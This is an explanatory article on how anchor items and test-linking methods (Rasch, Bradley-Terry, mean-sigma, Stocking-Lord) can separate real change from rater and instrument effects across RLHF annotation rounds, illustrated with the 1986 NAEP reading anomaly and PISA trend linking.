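# Anchor items, test equating and measurement invariance across annotation rounds

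## What repeated comparison items can show between annotation rounds

Anchor items are questions that a test, survey or labelling project repeats unchanged so that analysts can compare results from different occasions. Testing organisations use them to place two editions of an exam on one scale, which is called linking. (Equating is the strict form of linking, which makes scores on the two editions interchangeable.) Survey researchers use repeated questions to track attitudes over the years. AI developers face a similar problem when they pay people to judge language model outputs, pay for more judgments some months later, and find that the two sets differ. Each period of label collection, with its own raters, instructions and interface, is called an annotation round.

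Suppose a developer wants to know how much candour people want from an AI system. For each item, a rater reads a prompt and chooses between two answers. In one item, a user asks whether her novel is ready for publishers. One answer tells her that the first hundred pages drag, and the other praises her persistence and wishes her luck. Raters choose the candid answer 55 percent of the time across the spring round and 65 percent across the autumn round. These percentages do not establish that people have come to value candour more, although that may be true.

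The difference matters because developers train on these labels, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators mark which of two responses they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn a high predicted reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this procedure relies on an unstated theory of measurement, in which each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the signal when annotators disagree. They consider this a fair approximation where one answer is clearly better, but a poor one for many judgments that depend on values. A reward model trained on the autumn labels will score candour higher than one trained on the spring labels, regardless of what caused the ten-point increase.

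### Four sources of change

The raters may have changed their minds. Someone who liked reassurance in the spring may have grown tired of flattering chatbots by the autumn. The developer set out to find this change, but three other things can produce the same figures.

One is the raters themselves, both who they are and how carefully they work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns the safety testing of AI for mental health, Rater A gave 170 responses a "4" for how well they kept boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those same responses a "2". A project that employed Rater A in the spring and Rater C in the autumn would record a sharp drop in quality even if the responses had not changed. The reviewer can affect scores more than the period does even in routine work. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), the fortnightly batch explained 1.4 percent of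 the variance in an agent's scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent. Carelessness is a less likely explanation in the candour example, because it would have to change a lot to have that effect. Random clicking pulls any share towards 50 percent, so even if every attentive rater chose the candid answer, the proportion of random choices would have to fall by twenty percentage points to raise the figure by ten.

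The instrument, meaning everything a project uses to collect judgments, can change too. It includes the instructions, the interface, the order of the answers and the available options. A new guideline might ask raters to reward honesty, or a redesigned page might put the candid answer on the left more often. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the protocol alone can move scores. Four language models rated the same kind of material under two scoring protocols, and their mean scores differed between the protocols by 22 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the effect may be different for human raters.

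Finally, the item may have aged even though its wording has not changed. Examination questions leak, so *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends tracking each question's difficulty over time with the control charts that factories use, on the assumption that a question gets easier as more candidates see it. Preference pairs can also age because stock phrases of comfort that seemed kind in the spring may read as machine-written by the autumn. The circumstances an item refers to can change too. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) argues that this happens with English tests, because AI tools alter the communicative skills people need while the test tasks stay the same, and warns that standard statistical monitoring can miss the change.

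If every pair in the autumn round were new, annotators might have chosen the candid answers more often only because those answers were better written, or the comforting ones worse. An anchor pair repeats the same prompt and the same two answers, which rules out that explanation but not the other four.

### Two models and a missing zero

To say how large a change is, and what exactly has changed, analysts need a model of how people arrive at their choices. The standard one for paired comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a strength, *s*, and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two strengths:

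P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal strengths give an even chance. Solving for the difference gives s_A − s_B = ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A share of 55 percent corresponds to a gap of 0.20 logits, and a share of 65 percent to a gap of 0.62. The candid answers' lead therefore grew by 0.42 logits.

Educational testing has a model of the same form, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

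P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the Rasch model, a candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one logit higher has about a 73 percent chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI evaluation, derives the Bradley-Terry model from the Rasch model by replacing the question with a second competitor. Ability, difficulty and competitor strength are latent variables, which analysts can't observe directly and must infer from many responses.

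Both formulas contain only differences, so adding five to every strength, or to every ability and every difficulty, leaves each predicted probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the logit scale to degrees Celsius, where the gap between two temperatures has a meaning and the zero is a convention. Analysts have to choose a convention before they can print a number, and their choice affects what the results appear to show. Here are the spring and autumn results under three conventions, all of which reproduce the two percentages.

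| Convention | Candid, spring | Comforting, spring | Candid, autumn | Comforting, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths sum to zero | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Comforting answer set to zero | 0.20 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Candid answer set to zero | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.62 |

Candour appears to have gained in one row and comfort to have lost in another, and the data can't determine which is right. This matters little for a single repeated pair, because the gap is the same in every row and can serve as the result.

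The harm is greater when the rounds contain different pairs. We can treat each rater as a test-taker and each pair as a question, with the candid choice as the correct answer. The log-odds of a candid choice then equal the rater's support for candour minus the pair's threshold, which is the level of support at which the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. In the autumn the log-odds are 0.62. Support may have risen from 0.20 to 0.62 while the average threshold stayed at zero, or support may have stayed at 0.20 while the new pairs had an average threshold of −0.42 because their comforting answers were weak. If software fits each round separately and sets average support to zero in both, no rise in support can appear, whereas if it sets the average threshold to zero, the whole rise in log-odds appears as support. To give the two rounds a common zero, the analyst must hold something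 fixed across them, usually anchor items.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared human and machine judgments of hate speech. They used a corpus in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide. They had nine language models answer the same questions about some of the comments, then fitted separate scales to the human and machine ratings. The question difficulties on the two scales were not directly comparable, so they shifted the human scale until the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both, and then compared the other questions. The questions on respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on both scales. Those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the machine scale, which Sachdeva and Boudol take as a sign that language models have a much higher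 threshold for endorsing the most severe descriptions.

That last step depends on the choice of anchor. Joining the scales at genocide instead would have made the models look more willing than people to mark the milder offences, even with the same data. The difference in spacing holds with either anchor, but which end of the scale appears to have moved depends on the single question the analyst holds fixed. This is one reason testing programmes use many anchors.

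### Annotation as measurement

Testing and survey researchers built their methods on the idea that answers are measurements, which contain error and come from an instrument that can fail. Researchers working on AI data have mostly asked the simpler question of whether annotators agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They concluded that agreement is a poor substitute for this approach, because annotators can all misread the concept in the same way. They trace faulty labels to five origins: annotators who ignore the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, material that contains too little information, judgments that depend on personal values, and annotators who are the wrong people for the task. These origins fit the sources of change between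 rounds fairly well, but the scheme doesn't account for time, so it has no obvious place for a pair that was clear in the spring and outdated by the autumn.

Researchers rarely report whether annotators' labels stay consistent over time. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported whether the same annotator gives the same label twice. One of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed was unsure that anybody had ever done it.

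Such repeat checks would still miss differences in how annotators understand a question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If each applies their own definition consistently, a repeat check will find no problem. This is a failure of measurement invariance, which requires the relation between the latent variable and the answers to be the same in all groups or rounds. With two annotation rounds, the danger is that the autumn raters as a group understand the question differently from those in the other round, even though each of them is consistent. Survey researchers distinguish several levels of measurement invariance.

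The tool AI researchers have borrowed most eagerly is the many-facet Rasch model, which adds a term for the rater to the Rasch model for ratings on a scale. The log-odds of a rater giving one category rather than the one below it equal the quality of the output minus the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the rater and a threshold for the category. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower ratings than others to the same material. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries of news articles, using data OpenAI released from its early work on RLHF. On raw averages, the T5 model scored higher than the models trained with human feedback. After the analysis adjusted for severity and the raters' use of the scale, two of the human-feedback models scored higher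 than both T5 and the summaries written by people.

The adjustment works only where raters overlap in what they score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that if one group of raters scores material that no other rater sees, the model has too little information. Two annotation rounds with new raters and new pairs have no overlap at all, so harsher raters and worse outputs in the second round would produce the same ratings. Anchor items provide overlap between the rounds, and returning raters can too.

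A rater's general severity does not affect which answer they prefer in a pair. A rater who marks everything down by an amount *h* compares s_A − h with s_B − h, and *h* cancels, which is one of the attractions of paired comparison. A leaning towards one kind of answer does not cancel, for instance towards the longer one, the one on the left, or the candid one. Some of these leanings would be called biases, though the last might be called a value.

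Other work applies the borrowed methods to language models that act as judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models that score essays, checking how severe they are and how much their scoring changes between versions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a measurement model and then examines whether human annotators and language models find the same cases hard to judge. These methods are appearing quickly, but they come from two traditions with conflicting interpretations of a shift on the anchor items.

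### Two readings of the same shift

Suppose the developer repeated five anchor pairs, and the log-odds of the candid choice rose between the rounds by about 0.42 on four of them and by 1.5 on the fifth.

An analyst trained in educational testing assumes that the questions have stayed the same and the candidates may have changed. If this year's pupils do better on all the anchors, the analyst concludes that they are more able than last year's. By the same logic, the analyst would read the 0.42-logit shift shared by four pairs as a rise in support for candour. Something other than the raters' general support must have moved the fifth pair, so the analyst would suspect differential item functioning (DIF), in which people who are equal on the latent variable answer an item differently depending on their group. DIF between rounds is called item drift. The analyst would inspect the fifth pair and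 probably drop it from the link.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that when a link is fitted to all the anchors together, the assumption needs to hold only for the set in aggregate, so single items may shift if their movements offset one another. The assumption can still fail, and the anchors don't show when it does. If a new guideline had lowered every threshold by 0.42, the result would look exactly like a rise in support.

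*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same testing logic to AI systems. It uses ten benchmarks as anchors for a quality-adjusted price index of AI services, and checks whether each benchmark functions the same way for earlier and later systems. When systems were compared by calendar year, the check flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could test. These were put on an exclusion list for suspected contamination, meaning that benchmark material may have entered the training data. A more direct comparison, between systems from before and after a benchmark's release, was impossible for seven of the ten because no earlier systems were available. Treating an anchor that behaves differently from the rest as faulty makes sense when most anchors are sound, but here most of the tested anchors were flagged.

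The procedure is also circular, because an analyst needs a common scale to see that an item departs from the others, and that scale comes from the items. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) raises this concern about its own method, which uses a DIF statistic to pick anchor prompts before the languages have a common scale. To address it, the paper simulated data with faults planted in known prompts and checked whether the method found them.

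An essay-scoring board can check whether this year's markers are as strict as last year's by having them mark a batch of last year's essays. The essays haven't changed, so if the marks fall, the markers have become harsher. A testing analyst would attribute a shift shared by all the anchors to the people under study, but the board attributes it to the markers and subtracts the shift from the new marks.

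*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this logic in its simplest form to AI products that a language model scores daily. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a reserved set of human-labelled anchor items and tracks the gap between its scores and the labels. Changes in the product do not affect these items, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. Even with this clear interpretation, small shifts take many anchors to detect. In a trial that switched the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another, average scores on most criteria rose by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five incoming items, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60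 on another. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the same logic through an equation when they later placed language models on the human scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only each model's severity and the thresholds between categories. Any general difference between people and models then had to appear in the severities or the thresholds.

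In the candour study, the testing reading is that support for candour rose by 0.42 logits. On the scoring reading, the autumn raters leaned 0.42 logits further towards candid answers than the spring raters did. Subtracting that difference returns the autumn figure to 55 percent and leaves no change to report. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the data don't show which reading is right.

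Testing and essay scoring can each interpret repeated items in a fixed way because the roles are separate, with pupils being measured and markers doing the measuring. Annotators who answer questions about values fill both roles. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* makes this explicit for labels of racism, treating the annotators' outlook as both a result of the analysis and the basis for measuring the texts. Its model sorts annotators into groups that share a perspective, and each group's labels define a scale of severity on which the model places the texts.

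An analyst who calls anchor drift an artefact must assume that a change in the raters' values did not cause it. This assumption holds if those values stayed the same between rounds, or if choices on the anchor pairs do not depend on them. The shift itself cannot confirm the assumption, because it is the sum of any effect of the values and the effects of everything else. Li accepts a similar condition for machine judges. If the standard behind the human labels changes, the monitor still registers a disagreement, but there is less reason to blame the judge until someone refreshes the anchors.

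An analyst can make the assumption easier to believe by choosing anchors from outside the subject of study. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses survey questions about optimism or descriptions of one's own personality as reference points because they have no conceptual tie to authoritarianism. For preference labels, a similar anchor is a value-neutral pair, such as a correct sum and a wrong one. The two answers about the novel are a value-laden pair, so we would expect a change in the raters' values to affect which one they prefer.

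## The 1986 US reading assessment: the same questions in changed booklets

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American pupils and reports average scores for groups on a scale from 0 to 500. Congress requires the assessment, and in the 1980s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran it under contract to the US Education Department. NAEP repeats questions to track achievement over time. In 1986 it reused reading questions from 1984, and some pupils' scores fell so far that the officials in charge did not believe them.

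Pupils generally read better in 1984 than in 1971, although younger pupils had stopped improving (Olson, *Reading Skills Up but Leveling Off, Report Finds*, 1985). The 1986 data then unexpectedly suggested that reading had declined substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds and improved slightly among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ETS technical report, 1988). These declines were far larger than any previous change since 1971 (Mazzeo and von Davier, *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*).

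NAEP officials withheld the trend report they had planned for September 1987. Rothman reported their reasons in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988). Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, argued that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". The 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did scores in other subjects. Officials also asked test publishers and state testing offices, which had seen no similar decline.

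Beaton and colleagues looked for a fault in the statistics, the sampling and the types of question. They even considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing and might have upset some pupils. None of this explained the results. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out an effect from changes in the assessment itself. They also could not estimate such an effect from the existing data, because the booklets had changed along with the year, and a comparison of 1984 with 1986 could not separate the effect of the booklets from that of the year.

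### What had changed around the questions

The 1986 plan, which Messick (1985) set out in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, covered four subject areas. Mazzeo and von Davier list four kinds of change to the reading assessment. The old questions appeared in different blocks, so their positions within a block and the questions before them changed. Reading, which had shared its booklets with writing in 1984, now shared them with mathematics and science, and for 17-year-olds also with computer competence, history and literature. Each block lasted a minute or two longer but contained more questions. Finally, the ink colour and the length of the printed lines changed, and pupils filled in an oval instead of circling their answer.

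The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel found two further differences: the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier, and pupils had to answer more questions about their background.

Three weeks could matter because children learn to read quickly. *Environment for Embedding*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, estimates that testing three months earlier or later could move a state's average by up to 16 points on NAEP's fourth-grade reading scale. At that rate, 22 days could move the average by up to 4 points. The estimate comes from a later NAEP scale, so it is only a rough guide to 1986. An earlier test date also differs from a new booklet in that it gives pupils less time to learn.

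A change of booklet can lower reading scores even when the pupils' ability is unchanged. The Rasch model shows how, although NAEP used a more elaborate model from the same family. Suppose every repeated question is 0.2 logits harder in the new booklet because pupils are tired or short of time when they reach it. A pupil who had a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly now has a 55 percent chance. To link the 1986 scores to those from 1984, the analyst keeps each repeated question's difficulty at its 1984 value, so the extra wrong answers lower the pupil's estimated ability by 0.2 logits.

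Context effects, which are changes in performance caused by the setting of a question, are hard to predict, so nobody could have worked out from general principles how the 1986 booklets had affected the scores. *Environment for Embedding* reports that the size of these effects varies markedly between studies, sometimes for unknown reasons. Kiplinger and Linn, in *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration*, found only small differences when NAEP questions appeared in test forms that put the subjects in different orders.

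### Giving both versions in the same year

ETS settled the matter with an experiment in 1988. It selected two randomly equivalent samples of pupils at each age, gave one the 1984 materials under the 1984 procedures, and gave the other the 1986 version of both. Testing specialists call this a bridge study. If R stands for the pupils' average reading level in a given year, and c for whatever the new version adds to or takes from a score, the four sets of results are:

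| Year | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | R₈₄ | not given |
| 1986 | not given | R₈₆ + c |
| 1988 | R₈₈ | R₈₈ + c |

The difference between the two 1988 samples is c, apart from sampling error. Subtracting c from the 1986 result gives an estimate of how well pupils would have done on the old version that year. This assumes that the new version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988. Comparing 1984 with 1988 doesn't require that assumption, since both years have results from the old version.

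The change of version moved average scores by 2 to 8 points, depending on age. Mazzeo and von Davier put the effect at 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores spread), with 0.16 for 13-year-olds and 0.22 for 17-year-olds. These two effects were larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984. For comparison, the average reading score of 13-year-olds fell by 7 points between 2012 and 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs* (2026).

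Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Together with the original results, this shows which way the new version must have pushed the scores:

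| Age | First result, 1984 to 1986 | Effect of the new version | Change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Substantial fall | About 2 points down | Slight fall |
| 13 | Slight rise | About 6 points up | Slight fall |
| 17 | Substantial fall | About 8 points down | Slight fall |

The 6 points for 13-year-olds are converted from 0.16 standard deviations, and the directions are inferred from the first and last columns. By these figures, the original fall was somewhat more than 8 points among 17-year-olds and more than 2 among 9-year-olds.

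The row for the 13-year-olds is the most troubling. Lapointe had cited their normal scores as a sign that the other groups' scores were wrong, but theirs were wrong too, by nearly as much as the 17-year-olds'. Their slight rise looked plausible, so it raised no alarm. An organisation that investigates only results it finds implausible will miss errors like this.

The explanation is also weaker for the youngest pupils, because the new version accounts for only about 2 points of a fall that officials had found unbelievable. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, wrote that the drop resulted "in part" from changes in the order and context of the questions. Zwick and colleagues had conceded that the findings were not fully understood, and NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its published trend. The experiment compared two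 complete packages, so it could not separate the effects of question order, extra minutes and ink colour.

### Jeanne Chall's dissent

Jeanne Chall, a member of Haertel's panel who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, believed that pupils really had got worse at reading. She argued in a separate paper that the declines reflected changes in curriculum and teaching. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to read by matching letters to sounds, and she thought this might have harmed weaker 9-year-olds in particular.

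The panel found that the gap between high- and low-performing pupils was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, which the ETS review had missed. This fitted her argument, since the gap would widen if weak readers had lost the teaching they most needed. The majority thought instead that the technical changes might have hurt low-performing pupils most, and so pulled down the average. They also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. School reforms in 1983, such as stiffer graduation requirements, might have caused more students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who stayed.

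In reply to Chall, Haertel accepted that there might be reasons to expect some decline, but said that curricula do not change fast enough to explain one so large in two years. Like Lapointe, he was judging plausibility, and the panel reported in June 1988, before anyone had analysed the experiment. The later results mostly support Haertel. Pupils in 1988 matched the 1984 level on the old version, and a lasting shift away from phonics should not have reversed within two years. Still, a slight decline between 1984 and 1986 remained at every age after the correction, so Chall may have been right that part of the drop was real.

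### A frozen test and a changing one

Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," a sentence testing specialists still quote. They also recommended that NAEP use new items to measure long-range trends only after the items had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Haertel's panel asked for a continuing statistical audit of NAEP's data and findings. It also urged NAEP to ask pupils more background questions, although it had just named those questions as a possible cause of the problem. The Education Department agreed to fund studies of the test's administration, and ETS's new contract required extensive field testing before any design change.

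According to Mazzeo and von Davier, NAEP's staff came to assume that every change might matter unless they had evidence to the contrary. They linked assessments by repeating whole blocks of questions, and for years the long-term assessment reused identical booklets. When they wanted to change the design, they ran a bridge study modelled on the 1988 experiment.

NAEP now had two assessments. The long-term trend assessment kept its old content and procedures, while the main assessment could follow new ideas about what schools should teach. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, presents the separation as a consequence of the 1986 anomaly. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, dates it to 1984 for reading, when a redesign had already made comparison with earlier years doubtful. The accounts may differ mainly in emphasis, since NAEP could have started collecting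 data in parallel before the anomaly and kept the two collections strictly apart after it.

Andrew Ho describes an apparent paradox in which changing a test weakens the basis for measuring progress, while keeping it the same weakens the basis for measuring what students currently learn. According to *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022), a test that keeps an outdated definition of its subject can fail to detect real progress. For example, Kolen notes that the main writing assessment showed greater relative gains among high-school students than the long-term writing assessment did. NAEP's governing board dropped science from the long-term assessment planned for 2004 because the content was seriously out of date.

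A question can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. Kolen retells Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. Analysts can look for individual questions that drift in this way, but they can't control the outside events that cause the drift.

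Kolen considered four designs and saw most promise in two. One keeps a separate trend test and replaces a few questions at a time. The other relies on the main assessment alone and runs the old and new versions side by side whenever the assessment changes. NAEP used such an overlap when it updated the long-term assessment in 2004, and Haertel reports that results under the old and new procedures differed by just a few points.

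### What has to stay the same around an anchor pair

NAEP's repeated questions kept the same wording in 1986, but they did not work as anchors because the booklets and the questions' places in them had changed. In a labelling project, an anchor pair likewise includes the setting in which a rater sees it, as well as the prompt and the two answers.

In the candour study, then, the autumn raters should see the same two answers to the novelist under the same conditions as the spring raters. The instructions need to be identical, including any definition of a good answer, and the candid answer should appear on the left as often as it did in the spring. The preceding pairs should also be the same, because a rater who has just seen flattery lead someone into a bad investment may be more likely to choose candour than one who has just read about a bereavement. The time limit should match, and so should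 the length of the session before the anchor appears, since a tired rater may skim the longer answer.

Adding an answer option can change a result even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose 55 of 100 spring raters choose the candid answer and 45 choose the comforting one, and the autumn page adds a "no preference" button. If 10 of the 45 who would have chosen the comforting answer press the new button, and 2 of the 55 who would have chosen the candid one do too, the candid share of the remaining choices rises from 55 to 60 percent.

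The simplest protection is to copy NAEP and repeat a whole block, with the same anchor pairs in the same order at the start of every session, before raters see any new material. Shuffling the anchors among the new pairs is riskier because, although it averages out the effect of position within a round, raters would still see the autumn anchors after autumn material.

Developers often start a new round because they have better instructions, so freezing the old ones would defeat the purpose. They can instead run a bridge study, randomly assigning half of the autumn raters to the spring page and half to the new one. If the candid share on the anchor pairs were 55 percent in the spring, and in the autumn 57 percent on the old page and 65 percent on the new one, the new page would account for 0.34 of the 0.42 rise in logits since the spring. A bridge study takes a lot of labels, since even with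 500 independent judgments in each half, the eight-point gap between the pages would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The remaining 0.08 could come from changed values or a different mix of raters, because random assignment balances the two autumn groups with each other but not with the spring raters.

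## PISA: placing two rounds on one scale through common items

ETS could measure the effect of its new reading booklets because pupils received them at random in 1988. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years. Students cannot be randomly assigned to a PISA round because it depends on when they are 15. Each round tests a new generation of students with partly new questions, so a comparison between rounds has to rely on the questions that both rounds include.

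The 2025 round covered 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Reader's guide*. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average scores across 35 OECD countries fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics between 2022 and 2025. Science scores fell by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Students of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so the fall in reading is equivalent to about two-thirds of a year, though the OECD advises readers to use this conversion cautiously.

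### Different students and partly different questions

PISA assigns test booklets at random within each round, so the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* can treat students who took reading in the first hour and students who took it in the second as equivalent groups. The students of 2022 and those of 2025 are not equivalent groups, and PISA compares them to measure how they differ. Two groups that may differ in ability take partly different tests, and the questions that appear in both tests connect them. Testing specialists call this a common-item design for non-equivalent groups. The shared questions are called link items or anchor items.

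Raw scores on the whole test cannot give the trend. Suppose every question in the first round has a difficulty of −0.5 logits and the average student has an ability of 0. Under the Rasch model, this student answers 62 percent of the questions correctly. The average student in the second round is 0.2 logits more able but faces questions with a difficulty of 0, and answers 55 percent correctly. The raw score has dropped by seven percentage points although the students have improved.

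The percentage correct on the link items alone would show the direction of the change. But it leaves out the answers to every other question, and the size of the change depends on how hard the link items are. A gain of 0.2 logits raises a success rate of 50 percent by five percentage points, but a success rate of 90 percent by less than two.

Once both tests are on one scale, an analyst can also translate scores between them. If each test above has 40 questions, a student with an ability of 0 can expect about 25 correct answers on the first and 20 on the second, so a score of 25 on the first corresponds to about 20 on the second. An exam board that issues certificates needs equating, so that no candidate has a reason to prefer either test. A looser link is enough for PISA because it reports averages for whole populations.

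### Five link items

Five link items are enough to show how the methods work, although a real assessment would use more. The analyst fits the Rasch model to each round separately and sets the students' average ability to zero both times.

| Link item | Difficulty, round 1 | Difficulty, round 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
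| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Mean | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Because the average student in each round is set at zero, each difficulty in the table is relative to that round's average student. If a question's true difficulty is β and the students' true average is μ, the difficulty in the table is β − μ. When the question stays the same, β cancels out of the difference between rounds, leaving −(μ₂ − μ₁). A question that seems to have become 0.20 logits easier therefore suggests that the students became 0.20 logits more able. The five shifts average −0.20, so the students' average ability rose by 0.20 logits.

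To complete the link, the analyst adds 0.20 to every ability and difficulty from the second round, including the difficulties of questions that appeared only in that round. A new question with a difficulty of 0.50 moves to 0.70 on the first round's scale and can then serve as a link item for a third round. A testing programme can therefore replace its questions gradually and still track trends across rounds.

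Individual items may drift here too, as long as the drifts cancel out. But the mean shift requires every item to separate stronger from weaker students equally well, because the Rasch model has no parameter for differences in how well items do so.

### When the unit can change as well

Many programmes use a model that drops this last requirement. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination, *a*, which says how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability θ around the question's difficulty *b*:

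P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Now the unit is arbitrary as well as the zero. If an analyst doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every discrimination, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Software commonly settles the matter by giving the students in each round an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Linking then takes two numbers, a stretch *A* and a shift *B*:

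θ on the round 1 scale = A × (θ on the round 2 scale) + B

Difficulties follow the same formula, and discriminations are divided by A. The mean-sigma method chooses the two numbers so that the link items have the same mean and the same standard deviation (SD) in both rounds:

A = SD(b₁) / SD(b₂)  and  B = mean(b₁) − A × mean(b₂)

If the difficulties in the table had come from a two-parameter fit, their standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.98 would make A about 0.87 and B about 0.19. The average student would have gained 0.19 logits, nearly the same as under the simple shift, but the estimates for better students would change more. A student one standard deviation above the second-round average would be at 1.06 on the first round's scale, compared with 1.20 under the simple shift.

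Almost all of this compression comes from the fifth item. It was already the hardest, and it moved up while the others moved down, which made the second-round difficulties look more spread out. The other four items alone would give an A of 1.01. Mean-sigma therefore assumes that drift changes neither the average difficulty nor the spread, and with few items, a single hard or easy one can distort the spread. The mean-mean method avoids this by computing A as the average discrimination in round 2 divided by the average in round 1, but it assumes that the discriminations stay the same on average.

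All these methods treat the estimated difficulties as equally trustworthy, which they are not. If nearly everybody answers a question correctly, the data hardly show whether its difficulty is −4 or −5, because an average student would succeed 98 percent of the time in one case and 99 percent in the other. For mean-sigma that is a whole logit of disagreement. Haebara (1980) and Stocking and Lord (1983) proposed comparing the response curves instead, meaning the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. Both methods try out values of A and B until the curves from the two rounds lie as close together as possible. With P₁ for a link item's curve in round 1, P₂ for its transformed curve from round 2, and h(θ) for the share of students at each ability, the quantities to minimise are:

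Haebara: ∫ Σ (P₁ − P₂)² h(θ) dθ

Stocking-Lord: ∫ (Σ (P₁ − P₂))² h(θ) dθ

Haebara's method squares the gap on each link item before summing, so every item's curve should match. Stocking and Lord sum the gaps before squaring, so an item that has become easier can offset one that has become harder, and only the expected total score on the link items must stay the same. With A held at 1 and normally distributed abilities with a standard deviation of one logit, both methods give a gain of about 0.21 in the five-item example. The hard fifth item counts for slightly less than in the plain average because few students have abilities close to its difficulty.

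### Estimating both rounds together

An analyst can also fit one model to the answers from both rounds instead of fitting each round separately. This is called joint or concurrent calibration. Each link item has a single set of parameters, each round has its own average ability, and the calculation for each student leaves out questions the student never saw. The trend is the difference between the two averages.

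This uses all the data at once, but it assumes full measurement invariance for every link item. Failures of that assumption are also easier to miss, because each item no longer has two difficulties to compare. In the five-item example, the model would estimate one compromise difficulty for the fifth item, and an analyst would discover the problem only by checking how well that difficulty fits each round. Adding a third round to the model can also change the earlier rounds' estimates after they have been published.

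Calibration with fixed item parameters leaves the published results unchanged. The analyst keeps the link items at their first-round values and estimates the new students' abilities and the new questions' parameters on the scale those values set. (The Rasch illustration of NAEP's changed booklets worked this way.) This method again assumes full invariance, and it also assumes that the first round's values are exactly right. If the first round was small or unusual, its errors become part of the scale for every later round.

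### Giving an outlying item less weight

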